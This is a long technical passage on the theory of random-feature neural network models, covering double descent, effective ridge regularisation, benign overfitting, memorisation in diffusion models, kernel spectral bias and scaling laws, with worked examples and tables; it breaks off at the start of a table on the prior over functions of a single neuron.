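With as many neurons as examples, there is usually exactly one set of output weights that fits the data, and training has to use it however large the weights are. Suppose there are two training inputs and two neurons. One neuron outputs 1 at both inputs, and the other outputs 1 at the first and 1.01 at the second. If both labels are 1, the weights $(1,0)$ fit them. If an error of 0.2 turns the second label into 1.2, the only exact fit is $(-19,\,20)$. At a new input where the neurons output 1 and 1.1, the prediction then rises from 1 to 3, a change ten times as large as the label error.

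This happens because the two neurons respond almost identically to the training inputs. Only the tiny difference between their responses can produce different predictions on those inputs, and it takes large weights of opposite sign to amplify it. In matrix terms, $\Phi$ is nearly singular. A square random matrix tends to have at least one very small singular value, and label noise in the corresponding direction makes the weights very large.

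Adding a third neuron that outputs 0 at the first training input and 1 at the second removes most of the problem. Many sets of weights now fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is about $(0.50,\,0.50,\,0.19)$. The sum of squared weights drops from 761 to 0.54. If the third neuron outputs 1 at the new input, the label error moves the prediction there by only 0.2.

### The second fall

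Once an exact fit exists, adding a neuron cannot increase the smallest sum of squared weights among exact fits. The old solution still fits the data if the new neuron has a weight of zero, and the minimum-norm solution may have a smaller sum.

For an idealised kind of neuron, we can turn this observation into a formula for the test error. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, study neurons whose outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance $K(x,x')$. Once we know such a neuron's outputs at the training inputs, its output at a new input $x$ is a kernel prediction from those values plus an independent fluctuation. The variance of the fluctuation, $\tilde K(x,x)$, does not depend on the number of neurons and is zero at the training inputs. Adding up the neurons with their output weights $\hat a$ gives, for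 an exact fit without a ridge,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\text{test error})=\text{error of the kernel predictor}+\mathbb{E}\|\hat a\|^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\tilde K(x,x).$$

The averages on the right are over the draw of the neurons and over new inputs, with the training data fixed and the error measured against the true function. The kernel predictor is the minimum-norm fit of an infinitely wide model, so its error does not depend on the width either. Only $\|\hat a\|^2$ does. A standard formula for the inverse of a random normal matrix gives its average for $m>n+1$:

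$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat a\|^2=\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{m-n-1},$$

where $K$ is now the table of similarities between training inputs. The excess error is enormous just above the threshold and then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

Suppose there are 100 training inputs, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the others, and the labels are ±1. At a new input unrelated to all of them, the variance of the prediction over draws of the neurons equals the average sum of squared weights. Below the threshold, where the model can only fit by least squares, this variance is $m/(n-m-1)$.

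| Neurons | Variance of the prediction at an unrelated input |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

More data can also hurt if it moves a model towards the threshold. With 200 neurons, raising the number of examples from 100 to 198 raises the variance from about 1 to 198.

### The exact curve for non-linear neurons

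In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) calculated the whole test error curve for ReLU neurons, whose outputs are not normally distributed, and for most other common activations. In their model, the inputs and hidden weights are random points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and ridge regression fits the output weights. The target is the sum of a linear function with squared size $F_1^2$ and a random non-linear function with variance $F_*^2$. The labels also include noise with variance $\tau^2$.

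The result holds in the proportional limit, in which the number of neurons $m$, the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ all grow to infinity while $m/d$ and $n/d$ stay fixed. The test error, again measured against the true function, then approaches

$$F_1^2\,B+(\tau^2+F_*^2)\,V+F_*^2,$$

where $B$ and $V$ are explicit functions of the two ratios, the activation and the ridge. This limit suits the question better than letting $m$ alone grow, because it keeps the ratio of neurons to examples visible.

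As the ridge shrinks to zero, both $B$ and $V$ become infinite at $m=n$ and fall strictly as $m$ grows beyond it. The peak therefore appears even when the labels contain no noise. In earlier analyses of plain linear regression on random inputs, only the variance caused by label noise diverged, and the error was lowest with fewer parameters than examples unless the theorist deliberately left relevant variables out of the model. With random features, the largest models have the lowest error without this omission. For every fixed ridge that Mei and Montanari plotted, the error was lowest at the largest width.

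A ridge lowers the peak, since it forbids the exploding weights. If we choose the best ridge separately at each width, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily as neurons are added. At very large width, whether the best ridge is zero depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $F_1^2/(\tau^2+F_*^2)$. Above a critical value, any ridge makes the predictions worse, and below it some ridge helps. (Mei and Montanari take the ridge to zero after the other quantities have gone to infinity. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the exact minimum-norm fit behaves in the same way.)

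*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extends the finding about tuned ridges beyond inputs on a sphere. With the best ridge, adding neurons or data to a random-feature model never raises its test error, whatever the task, so infinite width is best. The derivation assumes that replacing certain functions of the inputs and of the hidden weights with normal random variables does not change the average errors. Experiments on real data agree closely with the resulting formulas.

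The pattern is similar in classification, although the peak is smaller because a misclassification rate cannot exceed 100%. In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) analyse the classifier that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Gradient descent with the usual classification loss approaches this classifier. They replace the random neurons with linear features plus noise that have the same means and covariances, and conjecture that the error stays the same. The test error also falls steadily with width. Exact fitting is possible at a smaller width than in regression, because only the sign of each prediction has to be right. For purely random labels, half as many features as examples are enough.

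### Which part of the error falls

Several sources of randomness contribute to the test error. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) separates their effects for ReLU features and a linear target with noisy labels. The calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but it agrees closely with simulations in 200 dimensions.

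| Part of the error | Source | At the threshold, with almost no ridge | As width grows further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | Random errors in the labels | Diverges | Falls to a positive level |
| Initialisation variance | The draw of the hidden weights | Diverges | Falls to zero, in proportion to 1/width |
| Sampling variance | Which inputs are in the training set | Stays finite | Stays constant |
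| Bias | The error that remains after averaging over all of these | Stays finite | Stays constant |

Widening the model beyond the threshold therefore helps only by reducing the noise and initialisation variances. It does not bring the average prediction closer to the target.

Mei and Montanari find that the bias diverges too, because they average only over the label noise when they define bias, so their bias includes the initialisation variance. The definition used by d'Ascoli and colleagues is more useful for comparing random features with lazy training, where the hidden weights are one of many possible random draws. It also explains why the peak remains when the labels are noiseless. The target is linear but the neurons are non-linear functions of the input, so the non-linear part of their outputs acts like noise that changes with each draw of the hidden weights.

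Training $K$ networks with different hidden weights on the same data and averaging their predictions tests this account directly. Averaging divides the initialisation variance, and the part of the noise variance that depends on the hidden weights, by $K$, but leaves the sampling variance and the bias unchanged. As $K$ grows, the peak disappears and the error curve becomes flat beyond the threshold. A very large ensemble of networks with almost no ridge penalty did better than a single network with the best ridge penalty.

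Averaging two networks and doubling the width of one have similar effects far above the interpolation threshold, but not near it. With 200 training examples, doubling a network from 100 to 200 neurons puts it at the peak in test error, whereas averaging two networks of 100 neurons does not.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also tried this on five-layer networks trained in full. The task was to separate CIFAR10 images into two groups of classes, using only ten numbers computed from each image. They multiplied the output by a factor $\alpha$ to make training lazier, and subtracted the initial function. With $\alpha=100$, the error of an average of 20 networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the random-feature theory predicts. With $\alpha=10$, it dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. The account above therefore fits lazy networks, but it is incomplete once the hidden weights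 move more. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that feature learning, which helps more at the smaller widths, may explain the difference.

### Fewer neurons act like a larger ridge

Below the threshold, a random-feature model has too few neurons to fit all the labels, which restrains it much as a ridge would. Jacot and colleagues make the comparison exact enough to calculate with. Divide the kernel of the $m$ neurons by $m$, so that it approaches $K$ as the width grows, and let $\lambda$ be the ridge. Averaged over draws of the neurons, the model predicts almost the same function as kernel regression with a larger, effective ridge $\tilde\lambda$. With $\gamma=m/n$ neurons per example and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between training inputs, the effective ridge is the unique positive solution of

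$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda+\frac{\tilde\lambda}{\gamma}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{s_i}{\tilde\lambda+s_i}.$$

Adding neurons lowers $\tilde\lambda$ towards $\lambda$. The theorem assumes normally distributed features and a positive ridge, and its error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

If all the eigenvalues are 1, the equation becomes quadratic:

$$\tilde\lambda^2+\left(1-\lambda-\frac1\gamma\right)\tilde\lambda-\lambda=0.$$

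The table gives the solutions for $\lambda=0.01$. Kernel regression with ridge $\tilde\lambda$ fits a fraction $1/(1+\tilde\lambda)$ of each label. The last column gives the variance of a single model's prediction at an unrelated input when the labels are ±1, calculated from Jacot and colleagues' formula for the average size of the output weights.

| Neurons per example | Effective ridge | Share of each label fitted, on average | Variance of one model's prediction |
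|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The effective ridge is a hundred times the one we chose when there is half a neuron per example, but only 11% larger when there are ten. The average prediction changes smoothly through the threshold, and the peak appears only in the variance of single models. The ridge of 0.01 limits that variance to about 4.5 at the peak, which would be infinite without a ridge.

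Without an explicit ridge, the effective ridge $\tilde\lambda$ vanishes at the threshold. In the flat example, it approaches $1/\gamma-1$ below the threshold and zero above it. With n or more neurons, the average of the exact fits is exactly the kernel predictor. Jacot and colleagues compared the average model with kernel regression using the effective ridge on 100 MNIST images of sevens and nines, and found nearly identical test errors.

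### Fitting noise without much harm

The formulas so far show that a very wide model predicts about as well as its limiting kernel method. But without a ridge, that method also fits every noisy label, so it is not obvious why its error should be low. Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well.

In high dimensions, the reason is that two independent inputs are nearly always almost perpendicular. The random-feature kernel is then nearly a linear function of $x\cdot x'$ for any two different inputs, and its non-linear part matters only when an input is compared with itself. Leaving out a constant, we can write it for inputs of length $\sqrt d$ as

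$$k(x,x')\approx c_1\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}+c_*\,\mathbf 1[x=x'],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ and $c_*$ are the parts of a neuron's output variance that come from the linear and the non-linear part of the activation. For the ReLU they are 0.25 and about 0.091.

If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, an exact fit solves

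$$\left(c_1\frac{XX^\top}{d}+c_*I\right)\alpha=y.$$

This is the equation for linear ridge regression with a ridge of $c_*$. At a new input, only the linear term of the kernel contributes, so the prediction is the same as the ridge regression's. At training input $x_i$, the second term adds $c_*\alpha_i$, which is exactly the amount by which the linear prediction misses the label $y_i$. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fit as a smooth part that captures the signal plus narrow spikes at the training points. The spikes fit the noise, and a typical new input is too far from all of them to be affected.

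This built-in ridge also explains the critical signal-to-noise ratio. Mei and Montanari's formula for it simplifies to $c_1/c_*$, which is about 2.75 for the ReLU. In linear regression, the ideal ridge is larger when the labels are noisier. If the signal-to-noise ratio is above 2.75, the ReLU's built-in ridge is already larger than the ideal one, so adding more ridge increases the test error.

How benign the overfitting is depends on the amount of data. For a very wide ReLU model with no ridge, a linear target and ten examples per input dimension, the limiting test error is about $0.0016F_1^2+0.102\tau^2$. The model fits the noise completely, but the noise adds only about a tenth of its variance to the test error. Ordinary linear regression on the same inputs does not fit every label, yet its noise term is slightly larger, about $0.111\tau^2$. With one example per dimension, the random-feature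 model's test error rises to about $0.29F_1^2+0.44\tau^2$. In low dimensions the argument fails, because many new inputs lie close enough to training inputs for the spikes to affect their predictions.

Simon and colleagues argue that some tasks require fitting the training data almost exactly to get the best predictions, which they call "obligatory" overfitting. This happens in kernel regression when the noise is low enough and the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's components decay as power laws with suitable exponents. Stopping well short of an exact fit then increases the test error substantially. They found that standard image data sets meet this condition for kernels derived from convolutional networks.

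### Memorisation in diffusion models

For a model that generates images, an exact fit can mean reproducing the training images. A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise added to images, and creates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If it minimised its training error perfectly, it would generate only copies of its training examples, unless their number grew exponentially with the dimension of the data. Large diffusion models copy some of their training images, but they also produce many new ones.

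Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that whether a diffusion model copies its training images depends on how long it is trained. They trained a convolutional network with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. The quality of the generated images levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copying began only after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. More data therefore lengthens the period in which training can stop with good images and no copies.

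The delay before the network began copying photographs remained proportional to the number of photographs even when every step used the whole training set. Larger training sets therefore don't delay copying simply because the network sees each photograph less often.

A random-feature model reproduces the two time scales. Bonnaire and colleagues consider Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions and train only the output weights, starting from zero. Gradient descent then learns separate directions in the space of weights at speeds proportional to the eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix. When there are many more neurons than examples and many more examples than dimensions, the relevant eigenvalues form two separate groups:

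- About $d$ large eigenvalues, of order $m/d$, belong to directions that describe the data distribution as a whole. They do not depend on the number of examples.
- About $n$ smaller eigenvalues, of order $m/n$, belong to directions that fit the individual training examples.

In the time units of the theory, learning a direction takes about $m/d$ divided by its eigenvalue. This time is constant for the large eigenvalues and of order $n/d$ for the small ones. The number of neurons cancels out of both, so in this model extra width does not make overfitting start sooner. In the experiments on faces, however, doubling the width roughly halved both times.

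In August 2026 Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues published a more detailed analysis of lazily trained diffusion models, with the number of examples proportional to the dimension. They distinguish overfitting, where the training error goes to zero, from memorisation, where the model copies its training examples. For a fixed level of added noise, training passes through three phases.

| Phase | Training time | What the model has learned |
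|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Of order $d$ | A linear rule for estimating noise, based on the covariance of the data |
| Overfitting | Higher powers of $d$ | On new inputs, a rule that treats the whole input as noise; near the training examples, narrow corrections that bring the training error to zero |
| Memorisation | Longer than any power of $d$ | The exact minimiser of the training error, which copies the examples |

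The training error is almost zero in the overfitting phase, as in benign overfitting, but here the smooth part gets worse. In reaching a low training error, the model loses what it had learned about the covariance. Its test error rises to a plateau, and in the memorisation phase it reaches twice that level. Early stopping is therefore important even though this training problem has almost no label noise.

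A lazy model can avoid copying its training samples and still be a poor generator. Throughout the generalisation phase and early in the overfitting phase, the distribution of its samples approaches a Gaussian that depends on the data only through their mean and covariance. A collection of faces has far more structure than a mean and covariance can describe. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues conclude that generating any other distribution requires feature learning, a suitable architecture such as a convolutional network, or data with low-dimensional structure.

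### What more width cannot do

The same limitation applies to random-feature regression. In Mei and Montanari's formula, the term $F_*^2$ remains however large $m/d$ and $n/d$ become, so the model learns only the linear part of the target. They compared three targets with the same linear part, using 300 examples in 100 dimensions. One had label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two had no noise but a quadratic term of variance 0.5. At every width, the three targets gave almost the same test error. The quadratic term therefore raised the error about as much as noise did, although it was perfectly predictable, and adding neurons did not help the model learn it.

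With more data, a random-feature model can learn non-linear functions, but adding neurons still improves it only up to the kernel limit. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) covers cases where the numbers of neurons and examples grow as different powers of the dimension. If there are far fewer neurons than examples, the number of neurons limits the accuracy. Once there are many times more neurons than examples, the test error levels off at that of kernel ridge regression.

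Adding random neurons therefore does not harm generalisation, because it averages out the variation from the random draw and brings the model closer to a fixed kernel method. The error of that method depends on the amount of data and on which functions its kernel fits most easily, and neither changes with width.

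## Which functions does a random-feature model learn easily?

A random-feature model can learn some functions from a few hundred examples and others only from millions. Its kernel determines which functions are easy to learn. Every kernel has a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. The model easily learns functions that consist mostly of eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

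### Why some patterns cost more than others

Polynomial regression gives a simple example. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the standard Legendre polynomial of degree $j$ has a mean square of $1/(2j+1)$. To produce a pattern with a mean square of 1, the constant polynomial therefore needs a squared weight of 1, while the degree-10 polynomial needs 21. The minimum-norm rule uses low degrees where it can, because they need smaller weights. Lavie and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to make this preference stronger or weaker. Rescaling made no difference when there were fewer polynomials than examples, because there was only one best fit. With more polynomials, it changed the test error, although a wide range of scalings worked well.

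Random neurons overlap with one another, so we first have to rearrange them into uncorrelated patterns. An eigenfunction $\psi_i$ of the kernel $k$, with eigenvalue $\mu_i$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,[k(x,x')\,\psi_i(x')]=\mu_i\,\psi_i(x),$$

where the average is over inputs from the data source. We can choose eigenfunctions that have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The kernel is then $k(x,x')=\sum_i\mu_i\psi_i(x)\psi_i(x')$, which means that the model behaves as if its features were $\sqrt{\mu_i}\,\psi_i(x)$. To produce $c\,\psi_i$ it needs a weight of $c/\sqrt{\mu_i}$, which adds $c^2/\mu_i$ to the sum of squares. A pattern with a small eigenvalue is therefore expensive.

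Now write the target as $\sum_i c_i\psi_i$, and let $\hat c_i$ be the learned coefficients. With many examples, component $i$ contributes about $n(\hat c_i-c_i)^2$ to the squared training error and $\lambda\hat c_i^2/\mu_i$ to the ridge penalty. The sum is smallest at

$$\hat c_i=\frac{n\mu_i}{n\mu_i+\lambda}\,c_i.$$

Ridge regression thus keeps components with large eigenvalues almost intact and shrinks the others towards zero. Gradient descent learns the components with large eigenvalues faster. With unlimited data and very small steps, it learns a share $1-e^{-\mu_i t}$ of component $i$ by time $t$, so a component with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long. Theorists call this tendency spectral bias.

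### Predicting the test error

Without a ridge, the formula for $\hat c_i$ would imply that the model learns every component perfectly from any number of examples. It fails because $n$ examples cannot tell infinitely many patterns apart. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, found a correction that replaces $\lambda$ with an effective ridge $r$. On average, the model learns a share $s_i$ of component $i$, where

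$$s_i=\frac{n\mu_i}{n\mu_i+r},\qquad r=\lambda+\sum_i\frac{r\mu_i}{n\mu_i+r}.$$

This effective ridge comes from having too few examples, whereas the one in the previous section came from having too few neurons. If $\lambda=0$, dividing the second equation by $r$ and rearranging gives $\sum_i s_i=n$. Each example therefore adds one unit to the total share learned, and the share is larger for patterns with larger eigenvalues.

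Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, develop the theory further. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their formula for the test error becomes, in this notation,

$$\frac{\sum_i(1-s_i)^2c_i^2+\gamma\,\sigma^2}{1-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac1n\sum_i s_i^2.$$

The first term in the numerator is the part of the target that the model misses, and the second comes from fitting noise. The derivations use non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, but the results closely match experiments.

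Suppose the target has two components, each with squared size 1, whose eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.001. The kernel also has many other eigenfunctions, with tiny eigenvalues that sum to 1, but the target contains none of them. There is no noise and no ridge.

| Examples | Share of first component learned | Share of second component learned | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.27 |
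| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.008 |

The model needs about a hundred times as many examples to learn a given share of the second component as it does for the first. With 1,000 examples, the learned shares of all the components add up to 1,000, and these two contribute only about 1.5. The components with tiny eigenvalues contribute the rest, a minute amount each, and together they form the narrow spikes that let the model fit every label exactly.

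With 100 examples, the test error would be 0.017 if the whole target, with squared size 2, lay in the first component, and 1.67 if it lay in the second. Canatar and colleagues call the match between the target and the kernel "task-model alignment". They measure it by the fraction of the target's squared size that lies in the first $j$ eigenfunctions, ordered by eigenvalue. If this fraction is higher for one target than for another at every $j$, the first target has the lower relative error at every sample size.

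Canatar and colleagues tested the theory with the tangent kernel of a two-layer network on two tasks from MNIST: separating zeros from ones, and eights from nines. The kernel's eigenvalues were almost the same for both sets of images. But the labels for zeros and ones lay more in the leading eigenfunctions, and the error on that task fell faster, as the theory predicted. The prediction requires the eigenfunctions and the target's components, which they calculated from the whole labelled data set. The theory in this form therefore explains why one task is easier than another, but we cannot use it to forecast performance on a task whose labels we do not have.

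Too few neurons can also limit accuracy, as the previous section explained. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, describe this limit for high-dimensional problems in which the eigenvalues have suitable gaps. When the numbers of neurons and examples are far apart, the smaller number determines how many of the target function's leading eigenfunction components the model learns, and the model misses the rest.

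### Inputs spread evenly on a sphere

If the inputs are spread evenly on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, grouped by degree. There are about $d^\ell/\ell!$ independent polynomials of degree $\ell$, and they all have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to the average of $k(x,x)$, which stays bounded, so each eigenvalue of degree $\ell$ is at most of order $1/d^\ell$. Learning the degree-$\ell$ part of the target therefore takes on the order of $d^\ell$ examples.

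*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the number of training examples $n$ lies well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target up to degree $\ell$ and essentially nothing of higher degree. No other method based on such a kernel can do better. With unlimited data, the same holds for a random-feature model whose number of neurons lies in that range. The hidden part of the tangent kernel reaches one degree higher with the same number of neurons, but it has $d$ times as many trained weights, so it has no advantage for a given number of weights.

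For $d=100$, the numbers are:

| Degree $\ell$ | Independent functions of this degree | $d^\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 100,000,000 |

The theorem determines only the power of $d$, and the middle column is probably a better guide to when learning starts. With 50,000 examples, a wide model would learn the linear part and most of the quadratic part, but almost nothing of the cubic part. If the labels are noisy, the test error can peak once for each degree. According to Canatar and colleagues, these peaks occur near or somewhat above the numbers in the middle column.

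Wide networks can show the same stages when all their layers are trained. Bordelon and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 500 neurons per layer and found that its error on a quadratic target fell only after about 200 examples. The network did not learn a degree-four target during the experiment.

### How design choices enter a random network

The hidden weights are random, but the designer chooses their distribution, the activation and the connections between neurons, and each choice changes the eigenvalues.

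The ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one, since $\max(z,0)=z/2+|z|/2$. Any weighted sum of ReLU neurons without offsets is therefore also linear plus even, so the model cannot learn a cubic part, however many neurons or examples it has. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this limitation by shifting the activation to $\max(z-0.5,0)$. Appending a constant coordinate to the inputs, as in the earlier example with inputs $(t,1)$, also works.

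Freezing the hidden weights changes the eigenvalues too. For inputs on a circle, the eigenfunctions are waves, and we can calculate their eigenvalues from the formulas for the two parts of the ReLU tangent kernel. The eigenvalue of a wave with ten cycles is 1,089 times smaller than that of a wave with two cycles in the frozen model, but only 74 times smaller in the linearised model. The frozen model is therefore much more strongly biased towards slowly varying functions.

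Depth has a milder effect. Canatar and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the ReLU tangent kernel fall more slowly with degree in deeper networks. This slower decay acts as a larger ridge while the model learns the low degrees. But depth does not remove the need for $d^\ell$ examples. With the usual random initial weights, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all input directions alike at any depth, so Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem still applies.

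Convolution can avoid this requirement, because each neuron responds only to a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues list locality, weight sharing and feature learning as ways to overcome the polynomial limit. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which allow about 4.8 billion independent cubic functions on a sphere. A patch of three by three pixels in three colours has only 27 numbers, which allow about 3,600. If the target is the sum of the same cubic function over all patches, a suitable convolutional kernel only has to learn one combination of these 3,600 functions. This may help explain why random convolutional filters worked so well on CIFAR10 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

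The distribution of the hidden weights can also build in knowledge of the task. Ghorbani and colleagues used the target $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$ in 30 and 50 dimensions. When the directions of the hidden weights were uniformly distributed, the tangent model did no better than a constant prediction. They then drew hidden weights only along the coordinate axes and trained only the output weights. The error fell far below that of a constant prediction, but choosing this distribution required knowing the form of the target.

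Training can supply such knowledge. In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) analyse "rainbow" networks, whose weights are random but correlated. They cite experiments in which, on some tasks, a trained network's weights could be replaced with random ones that had the same covariances, and performance remained comparable. The frozen features of such a network reflect the earlier training, so its success would not show that purely random features are enough.

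### The structure of the data

Real images are far from evenly spread on a sphere, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for the eigenvalues in this case. Let $v_1,v_2,\dots$ be the variances of the data along its principal directions, the uncorrelated directions in which it varies most. For kernels that treat all directions alike, the eigenfunctions are approximately products of one polynomial for each direction. If the polynomial for direction $j$ has degree $a_j$, the eigenvalue of the product is about

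$$\mu\approx b_\ell\;v_1^{a_1}v_2^{a_2}\cdots,\qquad \ell=a_1+a_2+\cdots,$$

where the number $b_\ell$ depends on the kernel, and therefore on the activation and depth. If all $d$ directions have variance $1/d$, the eigenvalue is $b_\ell/d^\ell$, as on the sphere.

With unequal variances, a quadratic function can be easier to learn than a linear one. Suppose the first direction has variance 0.3, the twentieth has variance 0.005, and $b_1=b_2=1$. A quadratic function of the first direction then has eigenvalue 0.09, which is 18 times that of a linear function of the twentieth.

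Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed data in two limiting cases. They found that it also works well on several image collections, including ImageNet. They predicted the test error of kernel regression at different sample sizes from the covariance of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the target, without calculating the kernel matrix. They also trained fully connected networks that learn features on CIFAR-5m, a much larger version of CIFAR-10. These networks learned the polynomials in the order that the formula predicts for kernels.

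We cannot infer how many examples a network needs from the order in which it learns functions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that linearised networks link architecture to inductive bias through the kernel, but often greatly overestimate how much data real networks need.

### Scaling laws

The test error of large networks often falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the training time. Random-feature models reproduce such scaling laws when the kernel's eigenvalues $\mu_i$ follow a power law. If $\mu_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and the part of the target beyond the first $i$ eigenfunctions has a squared norm proportional to $i^{-\alpha\beta}$, then a larger $\beta$ means the target is better aligned with the kernel.

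Without a ridge or noise, $n$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $n$ components, so the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha\beta}$. If $\alpha\beta=0.5$, halving the error takes four times as much data. For very well-aligned targets, with $\beta>2$, the error falls only as $n^{-2\alpha}$, because most of it then comes from the small unlearned part of the leading components. With unlimited data, the error falls with the number of neurons according to the same exponents. If the numbers of examples and neurons are both finite, the smaller one again limits the error.

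This symmetry between data and width depends on how the data are distributed. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies inputs in which most coordinates are zero most of the time, like rare words that are highly informative when they occur. A frozen random linear map compresses the inputs, and training fits only the output weights. Suppose coordinate $j$ is non-zero in a fraction $1/j^2$ of the examples. In 10,000 examples, few coordinates beyond about the hundredth are ever non-zero, and the model cannot learn the effect of a coordinate that is always zero in its training data. Extra width does not help, so the error falls more slowly with data than with width. Sous and Winer found a similar asymmetry in non-linear two-layer networks. Unequal exponents in a real network are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of feature learning.

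Random-feature models differ most clearly from trained networks in how their error depends on training time. A lazy model learns component $i$ after a time of about $1/\mu_i$, so its error falls as $t^{-\beta}$. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that a random-feature model captures how linearised networks scale, but that networks with feature learning have substantially different exponents when computation is divided optimally between width and training time. The kernels of networks with feature learning also change throughout training.

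*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the random-feature model to explain part of this difference. In the extended model, training can reweight and combine the initial features but cannot create new ones. If $\beta>1$, the sum $\sum_i c_i^2/\mu_i$ for the initial kernel is finite, and feature learning lowers the error without changing the exponent for training time. If $\beta<1$, the sum is infinite, the kernel keeps growing during training, and the error falls as $t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta=0.5$, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps in the lazy model but only about 32 times as many with feature learning. The exponent for width does not improve, because a narrow network can still only combine its initial features.

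The predicted exponents closely matched those of four-layer networks trained on waves on a circle. Changing only the activation function changed the exponent, as the theory predicts. The predicted exponents also fitted networks trained on an enlarged version of MNIST. On CIFAR-5m, convolutional networks improved at the predicted rate at first but faster later. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that features outside the span of the initial ones may be responsible. They also argue that many real tasks have $\beta<1$, in which case a lazy model would underestimate how quickly trained networks improve.

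### Smooth functions and short descriptions

A random-feature model has an inductive bias towards functions that are smooth relative to a kernel chosen before the data are seen. A function is smooth in this sense if $\sum_i c_i^2/\mu_i$ is small, where $c_i$ are its coefficients in the kernel's eigenbasis and $\mu_i$ are the corresponding eigenvalues. On the sphere, this favours low-degree polynomials. For images, it favours functions that vary mainly along the directions in which the images differ most.

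A function with a short description can be harder for a random-feature model to learn than one with a long description. In $d = 100$ dimensions, a linear function with arbitrary coefficients takes 100 numbers to describe, but a wide random-feature model can learn it from a few hundred examples. The function $x_1^3-3x_1$ has a very short formula, but by Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem, learning it takes on the order of $d^3$ examples, or a million if we ignore constants. The function depends only on $x_1$, but the kernel is rotation-invariant, so the model gains nothing from the other 99 coordinates being irrelevant.

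## Does a network with all its weights random already favour simple functions?

If we draw all the weights of an ordinary ReLU network at random, without training, it produces simple functions far more often than it would if all functions were equally likely. This bias depends on the network's components, and some other networks almost always produce complicated functions.

### From weights to functions

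The parameter-function map takes a list of weights $\theta$ to the function the network computes with them. Many lists give the same function. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 when its final sum is positive and 0 otherwise does not change if we double all its output weights. The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute $f$.

A single neuron with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise. If both weights come from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the prior is:

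| Function | Inputs classified as 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
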